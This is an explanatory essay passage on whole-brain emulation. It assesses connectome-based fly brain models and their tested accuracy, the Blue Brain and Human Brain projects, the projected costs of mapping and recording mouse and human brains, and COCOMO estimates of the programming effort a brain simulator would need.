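A commenter objected that the Human Genome Project had not progressed in this way, because most of the work had gone into developing the methods. Another argued that the individual cells are the difficult part, because they are complicated in a brain of any size. If so, researchers would succeed with the worm only when they were already close to succeeding with larger brains. Success with larger brains should come much later than success with the worm if the main difficulty were the wiring.

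### One rule for 127,400 neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fruit fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses. The wiring came from FlyWire, a connectome made from electron microscope images. Other software had predicted from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. These predictions gave every connection a sign (excitatory or inhibitory), which the worm's wiring diagram lacked.

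All the neurons in the model follow the same rule. Each has a voltage v, in millivolts, and an input g:

20 × dv/dt = −52 − v + g

5 × dg/dt = −g

Time is in milliseconds. Without input, the voltage settles at −52. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 for each excitatory synapse between the two neurons, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory synapse. When a neuron's voltage passes −45, the neuron fires, its voltage resets to −52, and it does not respond to input for the next 2.2 milliseconds.

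A resting neuron therefore has to gain 7 millivolts to fire. Because g fades while the voltage is still rising, a single synapse adds at most about 0.043 millivolts, so firing takes about 162 excitatory synapses acting at once, or fewer acting repeatedly.

The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter, meaning the only number the researchers chose to make it work. They took the other constants, fewer than ten, from earlier studies of flies. They ran the model in Brian2, an existing program for simulating neurons, so they did not have to write a simulator. The complete program is longer than the rule because it also loads the connectome and records the results.

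Other teams fit many more parameters. Shiu and colleagues mention a model with 734 free parameters that its builders trained on a task. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier fly model with 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses. Its builders lacked a complete connectome, so they had to write software to predict the connections from the neurons' shapes. They simulated the brain at rest, without any behaviour.

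### How well the fly model predicts

Shiu and colleagues tested their model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of it. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 signals a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. MN9 fired in one of 100 simulations after they shuffled the strengths of the connections, so the result depends on the real wiring.

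In the largest test, the researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for a movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause a movement, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. This makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 percent, which is probably the source of the accuracy figure in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

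That score makes the model look better than it is, because most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right in 92 cases, or 87 percent. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect. Across all their experiments, Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. Excluding this large test, they report 84 percent, which is the better guide to the model's accuracy.

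The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. One was that a class of taste neuron, which biologists had thought signalled attractive tastes, would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. The model also did well on a second behaviour, antenna cleaning.

The model's failures were mostly of a few kinds. Some arose because its neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas real ones often fire all the time. An inhibitory neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, perhaps by silencing a neuron that suppresses it, but the model has no such activity to silence. The model also did not reproduce the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to work by releasing small proteins as well as through synapses.

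Even strong sugar stimulation activated only 455 neurons, about 0.4 percent of the total. The tests cover two reflexes in a small part of the brain, so a model could pass them and still be wrong about nearly everything else a fly does. Shiu and colleagues did not try to reproduce hunger, memory or learning.

### What Eon Systems announced and what it showed

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, and eventually a human brain.

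Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It credits five people, including Shiu, who had joined the company, and describes their work as combining existing models. The brain model is the one from 2024. The body model is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. A third model, whose GitHub page lists 64 cell types and 44,000 neurons, simulates part of the fly's visual system.

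The program alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Some control turning, one sets the walking speed and others start grooming. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, compute the leg movements.

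Eon Systems acknowledges that its team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects movement, and that a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. The demonstration's visual system is "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The team had not yet given the body an escape response. Eon also says the result does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

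Eon showed that five people could join published models of a brain and a body into a working loop. Outsiders could not check how much the brain model contributed, because the company had released the code for that model but not for its connection to the body.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team responded by attaching a simulation of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thought that any random network might produce a walking fly in this way, and Shiu agreed that Eon's model was not a full copy of a fly.

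Brunton's team needed only a few months. Hobbyists have since done similar things with another fly connectome, and one of them made a fly that plays the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) looked at the code behind several of these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's maker says it was trained too heavily on one song and could not play others. Evidently, it is no longer difficult to write software that makes a connectome move something, but it is much harder to show that the connectome is responsible for the movement.

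### Comparing real and shuffled wiring

One test is to give a shuffled connectome the same training as the real one. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to walking. In the model, signals travel along the fly's real connections, and a small shared network updates every neuron. Each neuron also has its own few trainable numbers, which represent properties missing from the connectome. The model first learned to copy an existing controller and then improved by trial and error.

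On the hardest turns, the model with the real wiring was off course by 8.3 degrees on average. The model with shuffled connections was off by 13.6 degrees, and an ordinary neural network without a connectome did about as badly. In straight walking at the slower speed, the errors were 5.0 degrees with the real wiring and 7.8 with the shuffled wiring. The real wiring helps, but Turaga's worry was justified, because the model also learns to walk with shuffled connections.

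Training can also hide mistakes about biology. Jin and colleagues' model learned to walk and fly even though it treated the chemical glutamate as excitatory everywhere. In the fly's smell system, many of the neurons that release glutamate are inhibitory.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided the problem by training nothing. Their connectome has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They kept the neuron rule and all the constants from Shiu's model, although the new connectome has 35 percent more neurons and comes from a different fly.

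They then tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven passed, four worked only with some addition or qualification, and four failed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2 percent of the target neuron's input.

The fly model's near misses help show what programming is needed. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump. In the model, its signal did not reach the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because the two cells communicate mostly through an electrical junction that the connectome does not record. The researchers fixed this by adding one connection by hand on each side. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity on one side of the body, which has no effect in a model where all neurons start silent. These neurons behaved more realistically once the researchers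 added background activity.

The model's sense of smell needed a different correction. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent of the cells that encode odours respond to any one smell. In the model, 68 percent did, and most of them kept firing after the smell had gone. Reducing one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength brought the share of responding cells close to normal.

Each of these repairs is a very small change to a program. Finding the right change took much longer than making it, because it depended on earlier experiments with living flies. In those experiments, biologists discovered the electrical junction and measured how many cells respond to a smell. In a brain region without such experiments, the model's output would still be wrong, but the researchers would not know which line to change.

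### How much the connectome contributes to navigation

Minnick and colleagues also put their network in the NeuroMechFly body and let it search for odour sources behind walls. It reached 95 percent of them, compared with 18 percent for a shuffled network and about 7 percent for random wandering. When they replayed the same leg commands from a rotated starting position without sensory feedback, the fly reached 2 percent.

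These results look stronger than they are because the researchers wrote the steering rule themselves. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and multiplies the difference by a single number from the brain, which represents how attractive the smell is. The real wiring makes this number 1.41, while the shuffled wiring makes it 0.11. When the researchers set it to 1.44 by hand, the fly with shuffled wiring reached an average of 2.55 of 3 sources in a test where it had reached almost none. A fly with no mushroom body, the region that learns about smells, then reached all three. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the connectome supplied the attraction to the smell and a handwritten rule did the steering.

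Learning required one more rule in the program. The rule weakened certain synapses whenever the fly received a simulated punishment, and it was the same for all 8,377 connections that could change. Before training, all 20 flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. But punishment without odour had the same effect, so the flies had not learned to connect the two. They learned to do so only after the correction to the smell pathway.

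### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Models of the mammalian cortex have been more detailed and far more expensive. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to reconstruct brain tissue in as much biological detail as possible. Its best-known result, published in 2015 in a paper with 82 authors, is a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. No connectome of the tissue existed, so software placed the synapses where branches of neighbouring cells came close together, within limits set by experimental data.

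The Blue Brain team sorted its neurons into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour, whereas the fly model uses one rule for four times as many cells. The extra types require more measurements and settings, but the model still needs far fewer types than neurons. The simulated tissue reproduced a range of experimental findings about cortical activity. It had no body or senses, so nobody could test whether it produced the right behaviour.

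In a 2009 talk, Markram said that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. He helped to found the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 with backing from the European Union. It involved around 500 researchers and cost about €600 million. At €100,000 per person-year, that would pay for 6,000 person-years, twice Turing's estimate for a program that could hold a conversation. However, the total includes more than programming, since much of the money went to experiments, computing and shared databases.

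The Human Brain Project did not produce a simulated human brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised its narrow goals and its management, and threatened a boycott. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project then changed its leadership and concentrated on tools and data for other researchers. Missing Markram's date is not good evidence that the software would have been too long to write, because the project lacked a map of the human brain's connections and a complete simulation was no longer its main goal.

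In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute published a model of the part of the mouse cortex that handles vision, with about 230,000 neurons. They built two versions with identical connections to test how much detail such a model needs. One version has neurons with detailed branches, and the other treats each neuron as a single point. The two performed similarly on the overall firing rates that the researchers examined. This favours simpler neuron models, but firing rates are an easier test than behaviour.

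In November 2025, the institute and a group of Japanese researchers presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, with nearly 300 times as many neurons as the Blue Brain model. The achievement was running such a large and detailed model, but the simulation did not reproduce any mouse behavior.

### Size, staff and tested behaviour

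Lines of code would be the best measure of software effort, but comparable counts are missing, so the table shows what each project's builders had to specify about the neurons. The number of authors and named builders is only a rough guide to staffing. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | What the builders specified | People | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
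| OpenWorm, 2018 | 302 | about 7,000 | several levels of detail | volunteers, 19 authors | no settled set of behaviours |
| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | 207 types of neuron | 82 authors | activity of cortical tissue |
| Shiu and colleagues, 2024 | 127,400 | 50 million | one rule, one free parameter | 27 authors | feeding and grooming circuits |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | about 140,000 | 50 million | the same rule, links to a body | 5 builders | demonstration of walking, grooming and feeding |
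| Minnick and colleagues, 2026 | 172,433 | 35.7 million | the same rule, links to a body | 7 authors | 15 pathways, finding odours, learning |
| Allen Institute, 2020 | 230,000 | – | two levels of detail | – | firing rates in visual cortex |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | detailed neurons | – | speed and scale |

The number of neurons in a model has no clear relationship with the number of rules or people it required, as one would expect if synapses are data rather than code. Researchers have worked for decades on the worm's nervous system, the smallest of the three, while seven people were able to apply an existing rule to a much larger one. The projects that needed the most work aimed for the most biological detail or had the hardest goal.

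Seven models are a small sample, though, and three of them use the same rule for the fly's neurons. Their standards of success also differ. OpenWorm aims to reproduce a whole animal's behaviour, whereas the fly models have to reproduce particular pathways correctly. To meet OpenWorm's goal, the fly models would have to include hormones, hunger, electrical junctions and the fly's other forms of learning, and nobody knows how many more rules that would take.

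Small modelling teams also depend on a great deal of earlier work. According to Mineault, correcting the FlyWire connectome took 33 person-years before anyone could simulate it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly pursuing brain emulation, so the field supplies less than 500 person-years of work a year.

The fly model's success may also not carry over to humans, because learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. One fly's brain is very similar to another's, and its wiring determines much of what the fly does, so a model with one rule and a good map can capture much of that behavior. A model of a human brain would need rules for how its synapses change over hours and years. The 2024 fly model cannot help find those rules because its synapses never change.

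## What it would cost to map and record a brain

The fly models could run on one short rule because other researchers had already mapped the fly's wiring. Nobody has mapped a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly's. Recent estimates suggest that mapping one and finding out what its neurons do would take far more work than writing the simulator.

### Proofreading a mouse connectome

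In 2023 the health research charity Wellcome published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), the plan would require twenty microscopes running for about five years. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

Proofreaders correct mistakes made by the tracing software, which may split one neuron into several pieces or merge several neurons into one. Even rare errors matter because an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses about 50,000 images per millimetre if each image covers 20 nanometres of depth.

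Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year that is 200 million hours, or 2.9 hours per neuron, and the dollar figures then imply a cost of $35 to $105 an hour:

70 million neurons × 2.9 hours × $35 to $105 ≈ $7 to $21 billion

The most difficult neurons take much longer than 2.9 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 40 hours for a pyramidal neuron, a large branching cell of the cortex, which costs $400 if proofreaders earn $10 an hour. If every mouse neuron took that long, proofreading them all would take 1.4 million person-years and cost $28 billion. But most mouse neurons are in the cerebellum, and many of those are small. If only the 8.6 million neurons of the neocortex took 40 hours each and the rest took half an hour, about as long as a fly neuron, the total would be about 190,000 person-years. That is nearly twice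 Wellcome's figure, but at $10 an hour it would cost only $3.7 billion.

Sources that cite Wellcome's plan give different figures for its cost. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives $10 billion over 15 years, while Zanichelli and colleagues cite the plan for "upwards of $1 billion" in proofreading. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, gives $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would be $14 to $30 billion, but also gives a total of $7 to $21 billion. All of them identify proofreading as the largest cost.

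Forecasts of proofreading labour have been much too high before. Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis once expected the adult fly brain to need 500 to 5,000 person-years of manual work. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, the finished map took 33 person-years, shared among 287 researchers and a group of volunteers. The forecast was reasonable for the methods of its time, because tracing by hand took 11.2 hours per neuron, or about 780 person-years for 140,000 neurons. Software then cut the time per neuron to less than half an hour. Schlegel and colleagues had also predicted that better automation would deliver the map within five years.

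### Three ways to make the map cheaper

Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron including every step. In Payne's breakdown of the older method, imaging costs $300 million, and aligning the images and tracing the cells by computer costs another $800 million. Even with free proofreading, that method would cost eleven times Schons's figure.

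Expansion microscopy could reduce the cost of imaging. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are 50 nanometres wide. Researchers therefore embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, a 50-nanometre axon is 800 nanometres wide, so a light microscope can follow it. An advanced electron microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, whereas a fast light microscope for expanded tissue costs $175,000 to $250,000.

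Researchers have demonstrated the necessary detail and speed, but in different systems. A method called LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace every neuron in the sample. At that rate, 74 microscopes running continuously would take five years to image a whole mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. Another system imaged entire mouse brains in a day per colour, but far too coarsely to trace all the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues see combining sample preparation like LICONN's with faster optics as the obvious next step.

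Molecular labelling is meant to reduce proofreading. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit whose PRISM method uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 marker proteins. Antibodies then stain the proteins in different colours. If a damaged slice interrupts an axon, software can look for the same combination on the other side of the gap. In a test on 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, the labels made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

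Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. In a whole mouse brain, about 267 neurons would share each combination, so the software would still have to use their shape and position to tell them apart. The viruses also have to reach nearly every neuron, but the injected kind that Zanichelli and colleagues mention reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. In December 2024, Payne hoped to increase both the number of combinations and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year and to map a mouse brain within five years. The hippocampus sample was a 50,000th of a mouse brain, so reaching a whole brain at that rate would take about 4.7 years, which leaves almost no room for delay.

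PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google Research released in 2025, also reduces proofreading. It proposes ways to join fragments of neurons, and a neural network trained on thousands of corrected examples scores how much the result looks like a real cell. Its developers report an 84-fold increase in the tissue proofreaders can check in a given time, though this was on high-quality images from one type of microscope. Schons gives the rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. At $10 an hour, that would cost $74 million, most of Schons's budget.

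His estimate therefore depends on several advances working together on a much larger scale than anyone has tried. When he wrote, researchers had completely mapped ten worms and two flies, but no mouse. Later in the essay, he gives a more cautious figure of "low hundreds of millions" for the first mouse and tens of millions for each one after it, assuming software does almost all the proofreading.

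A Harvard-led team received a budget of $33 million to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus with electron microscopes, although changes at its US government funder have since put the money in doubt. At the same price per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain would cost $1.65 billion. Some of the $33 million pays for developing methods, so later projects should be cheaper, but the price would have to fall by a factor of about 16 to match Schons's figure.

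### Costs in the 2025 report

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Schons, Zanichelli and others, collects published results on recording, mapping and simulating the brains of five species. It also scores existing computer models from 0 to 3 on ten features, and no model scored well on all ten. Schons, who led the project, says the work took more than 3,500 hours and included discussions with more than 50 researchers.

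The report's historical costs, in 2025 dollars, cover preparing the tissue, imaging it, tracing the neurons and correcting the result. The figures for past projects are best estimates, and those for current costs come from experts. The table also lists totals for whole brains and the maximum price per neuron under each of two budgets.

| Brain | Cost per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | $5 million |
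| Young zebrafish, recent | about $100 | about $10 million |
| Mouse at the price of a pyramidal neuron, proofreading only | $400 to $1,000 | $28 to $70 billion |
| Mouse, on a $1 billion budget | $14 | $1 billion |
| Human, on a $100 billion budget | $1.16 | $100 billion |

The last two rows use the budgets in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report. It also projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. That would be a hundredfold drop in about five years, whereas the previous drop, from $16,500 to $100, took almost forty. The older prices also come from much smaller brains. Zanichelli and colleagues found that proofreaders have considerably more trouble with mammalian neurons than with fly neurons.

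Storing the images is a smaller but still substantial problem. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex produced 1.6 petabytes, according to Zimmer (2025), so a whole mouse brain would produce about 800 petabytes. Payne estimates that keeping that much raw data in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times Schons's budget for the entire map. For a human brain, Tom's Hardware's *Full scan of 1 cubic millimeter of brain tissue took 1.4 petabytes* gives a rough estimate of 1.6 million petabytes and a storage cost of $50 billion. However, Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks brain images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which could reduce the cost for a human brain to about $400 million.

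Computers are closer to being ready. Schons estimates that a simple model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and about 20 of the graphics processors used for AI, and that a human brain model needs about 20,000 processors and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is close to the 2008 roadmap's requirement for a model of single neurons firing. The main difficulty is moving data between processors fast enough, not doing the arithmetic. Researchers at Fudan University have already run a network of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 processors, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They had to guess its wiring from medical brain scans, which are far too coarse to show individual cells.

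The summary concludes that the main barrier is "more and higher quality experimental data", not hardware or algorithms. It lists adapting OpenWorm's software to other animals among possible projects costing $1 million or more, and a first mouse connectome among those costing $100 million or more. These categories are rough, and the people who chose them want to raise money for the field. But the worm's case supports their conclusion, since computers have been fast enough for decades and there is still no good model of the worm.

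### Why recording lags behind mapping

Mapping uses dead tissue, which researchers can slice up and divide among as many microscopes as they can afford, over ten years if necessary. To record activity, they have to measure all the neurons in a living animal at once, many times a second, without damaging the brain or stopping the animal from behaving normally.

No current method can do this for a mouse. Electrodes detect individual signals with precise timing, but each electrode has to pass through tissue, and a set usually records up to a few thousand neurons. Microscopes can record far more neurons if the cells carry a protein that glows when they are active. But brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and the glow often changes too slowly to show each signal.

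The largest such recording covers about a million mouse neurons, measured twice a second. Schons assumes that a complete recording would measure all 70 million neurons 200 times a second:

70 million × 200 = 14 billion measurements a second

This is 7,000 times as many as the existing recording made. According to the report's summary, the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, a complete mouse recording would be about 55 years away and a human one about a century. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because tissue would still scatter light however good the sensors became.

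Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, even when the brain is small. The best recordings of the worm cover about half of its neurons, and less than a third when it is free to crawl, because its head then swings by nearly twice its own width each second. In young zebrafish, microscopes can image about 80 percent of the brain, but usually only a few times a second.

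### What a map leaves out

A connectome might show twenty synapses from one neuron to another without showing how strongly the first affects the second. The strength depends on the receptors at the synapses and on the ion channels, the pores that control electric currents through a neuron's membrane. Electron microscope images show very little about either.

Recordings of normal activity help, but they can fit several explanations equally well. If one neuron regularly fires just after another, the synapse between them may be strong, the second neuron may be so close to firing that a weak signal is enough, or both may be responding to a third neuron. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by switching on the first neuron and watching the second, as Dalrymple planned to do in worms.

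A connectome makes such experiments more manageable by showing which pairs to test. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only 0.01 percent are directly connected, which leaves about 2 million to test. Testing that many might be possible in flies, because biologists can breed animals with light-sensitive switches in chosen types of neuron. The human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, and biologists have no comparable way to switch on its single cells, so testing every connected pair in it is impossible.

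For large brains, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to predict what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry. Researchers would first learn this relationship in small animals by recording a brain's activity and then mapping the same brain. A team from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus has recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the proofreading was still unfinished in early 2026.

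Expansion microscopy could help with the chemistry, because stains can mark more than 20 proteins in the same piece of tissue. LICONN has also revealed electrical junctions between the brain's support cells, which electron microscopes usually miss. Schons warns that a neuron's behaviour might turn out to depend on hundreds of different molecules. He calls the whole approach speculative, and nobody has shown that findings from a fish would hold for a human brain. A scan also captures a brain at one moment, so it cannot show how the synapses change as the brain learns.

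Schons suggests that, if a fly or fish model succeeds first, a convincing mouse model could be built in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Either could cost ten times as much, and the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. He expects the first human model to be generic, assembled from many people's data. It would not reproduce any particular person's memories, so it would not be a whole brain emulation in the strict sense.

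### From a mouse to a human

The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If p is the share of neurons that a person has to correct, a simple formula gives the cost of a map:

total = neurons × ($1.43 + p × $400)

In the formula, $1.43 is Schons's price per neuron, used as the cost of everything except human proofreading. The $400 is the cost of 40 hours of proofreading at $10 an hour.

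| Share needing correction | Mouse | Human | Human proofreading in person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $28 billion | $35 trillion | 1.7 billion |
| 10% | $2.9 billion | $3.6 trillion | 170 million |
| 1% | $380 million | $470 billion | 17 million |
| 0.1% | $130 million | $160 billion | 1.7 million |
| None | $100 million | $120 billion | none |

Proofreading costs more than everything else combined unless the share of neurons proofread falls below one in 280. An 84-fold improvement like the one reported for PATHFINDER would bring the cost of proofreading close to that in the 1 percent row. That would make a mouse map affordable for a large research programme, but a human map would still need millions of proofreaders for several years. Even at 0.1 percent, proofreading a human map would take about 160 times as much labour as writing the Linux kernel, which one tool put at 10,900 person-years.

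Without proofreading, the human map would cost about $120 billion, close to the $100 billion that Schons gets by multiplying his mouse estimate by a thousand. The map alone would cost more than the tens of billions he suggests for a complete human emulation, so his budget depends on imaging getting much cheaper by the 2040s.

The formula probably overstates the labour, because 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum and most of them are small. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex took 40 hours each, the person-years would fall by about four-fifths. The formula probably also understates the cost of imaging, which depends on volume. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the human brain at 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, twice the ratio of their neuron counts, so the $120 billion could be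 nearer $240 billion.

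## Why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Estimates of the programming work vary even more widely than estimates of the mapping work. The shortest program anyone has proposed for a brain has about a million lines of code, while one with a line for every synapse would have at least 180 trillion. Part of the gap could come from different assumptions about how fast people program or how difficult the job is. COCOMO, a standard formula for estimating software effort, helps measure how much each assumption matters.

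### A formula fitted to past projects

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, published the original COCOMO (short for Constructive Cost Model) in 1981. A later version appears in USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000):

person-months = A × (thousands of lines)^E × M

The constant A is 2.94. M is the product of 17 multipliers for factors such as the program's complexity and the staff's experience, and it equals 1 in an average project. The exponent E makes each line take more effort in a large project, because more people have to coordinate and more parts have to work together. E is 0.91 plus a hundredth of the sum of five ratings of the project's novelty, the strictness of its requirements, its handling of risk, its teamwork and the maturity of its methods. At the nominal settings the ratings add up to 18.97, so E is about 1.10.

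For a million lines of code, the formula gives

2.94 × 1,000^1.0997 ≈ 5,850 person-months ≈ 490 person-years

A companion formula for the schedule gives a little under five years, with about 100 people. For 1.8 × 10¹⁴ lines, one for each synapse at the low end of AI Impacts' count, the result is

2.94 × (1.8 × 10¹¹)^1.0997 ≈ 7 × 10¹² person-months ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ person-years

On the companion formula, that project would employ 157 million people for 3,700 years.

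The second calculation extends the formula far beyond the data it is based on. The USC Center for Software Engineering fitted the constants to 161 projects, and its manual calls a product of a million lines "very large". The program for the synapses would be 180 million times longer. At that length the estimate depends heavily on the exponent. Moving all five ratings that set it from best to worst multiplies the effort by 9 for a million lines, but by 3,600 for one line per synapse.

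Different versions of the COCOMO formula give different estimates even for software that exists. For the Linux kernel's 32.45 million lines, COCOMO II gives about 22,400 person-years, roughly twice the 10,900 that sk's counting tool reported. The tool's figure matches the 1981 version of the formula.

### The estimates in common units

Turing counted binary digits and Yudkowsky counted function points, so comparing their figures with the others requires converting them to lines of code. According to the COCOMO II manual, one function point typically takes about 128 lines of C, 55 lines of C++ or 640 machine-code instructions. Turing's 10⁹ digits held about 50 million instructions, which at five instructions per line is 10 million lines of C. Yudkowsky's 25,000 function points become 3.2 million lines. The table treats the other estimates as if they were also for programs in C.

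| Estimate | What the estimator started from | Lines of C | Person-years at 3,000 lines a year | Person-years by COCOMO II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | the genome | 1 million | 330 | 490 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | modules of the cortex | 3.2 million | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| Turing, 1950 | storage for a conversation | 10 million | 3,300 | 6,100 |
| Blog post, 2012, low end | comparison with other software | 1 billion | 330,000 | 970,000 |
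| Blog post, 2012, high end | comparison with other software | 1 trillion | 330 million | 1.9 billion |
| One line per synapse | synapses | 180 to 320 trillion | 60 to 107 billion | 580 billion to 1.1 trillion |

Turing estimated 3,000 person-years, almost the same as the standard rate gives for his program. He assumed that a programmer writes fifty instructions a day, which is equivalent to ten lines of C, or 3,650 lines in a year without holidays. That rate is ordinary by later standards, so his total differs from the others because of the length of his program.

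The three smallest programs are within a factor of ten of each other in size, but they would do different things. Turing's would hold a conversation, while the other two would supply a brain's innate design. The Oxford roadmap is not in the table because it gives no line count.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from a nominal project of a million lines. Each row changes one assumption from its most favourable value to its least favourable and gives the effect on person-years. The figures in every row but the first come from COCOMO II's settings.

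| Assumption | Range | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimator counts | the genome, or one line for every synapse | 180 million |
| Difficulty of the program and limits of the computer | 8 multipliers, easiest to hardest | 37 |
| Ability, experience and turnover of the staff | 6 multipliers, best to worst | 17 |
| Organisation and novelty | 5 ratings that set the exponent | 9 |
| Reuse | 80 percent of the code already exists, or none | 5 |
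| Programming language | Perl or C, for the same function points | 5 |
| Tools, location and deadline | 3 multipliers, best to worst | 3 |

The first row assumes that every line takes the same effort. With COCOMO's exponent, the factor rises to 1.2 billion.

The other six rows multiply to about 400,000. No real project would have the worst value for every one, and even then the product would be 440 times too small to account for the first row. A single change in what the estimator counts has about as much effect as all 17 multipliers combined. Counting one line for each of 86 billion neurons, instead of one for each synapse, shortens the program by a factor of about 2,100, while moving all the multipliers from their best values to their worst changes the effort by a factor of about 2,000.

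Output per programmer varies about as much in simpler estimates. The two daily rates in the 2012 blog post differ by a factor of 17.

A brain program would probably be near the difficult end of the scale. The USC Center for Software Engineering reserves its top complexity rating for work such as "highly accurate analysis of noisy, stochastic data", which is a fair description of brain modelling. That rating multiplies the effort by 1.74 and raises the estimate for a million lines from 490 to 850 person-years. If the program also had to use 95 percent of the computer's processing time, the total would be about 1,400 person-years.

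Reuse works in the opposite direction. The manual cites a NASA study of nearly 3,000 reused modules, in which finding a module and fitting it in cost about 5 percent of the effort of writing it, even if nobody changed it. If 800,000 of the million lines already existed, they would count as 40,000 new ones:

200,000 + 0.05 × 800,000 = 240,000 equivalent lines ≈ 100 person-years

Shiu and colleagues benefited from reusing software when they ran their fly model in an existing simulator. But in the worst case, adapting an existing module takes twice as much work as writing a new one.

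COCOMO's rules for counting lines also affect the choice between counting the genome and counting synapses. They exclude generated code and copies that a compiler makes from one original. If a programmer wrote one rule for synapses and a compiler made 180 trillion copies of it, COCOMO would count only the original. Existing brain simulations share rules among synapses, so the synapse count would greatly overstate their number of lines of code.

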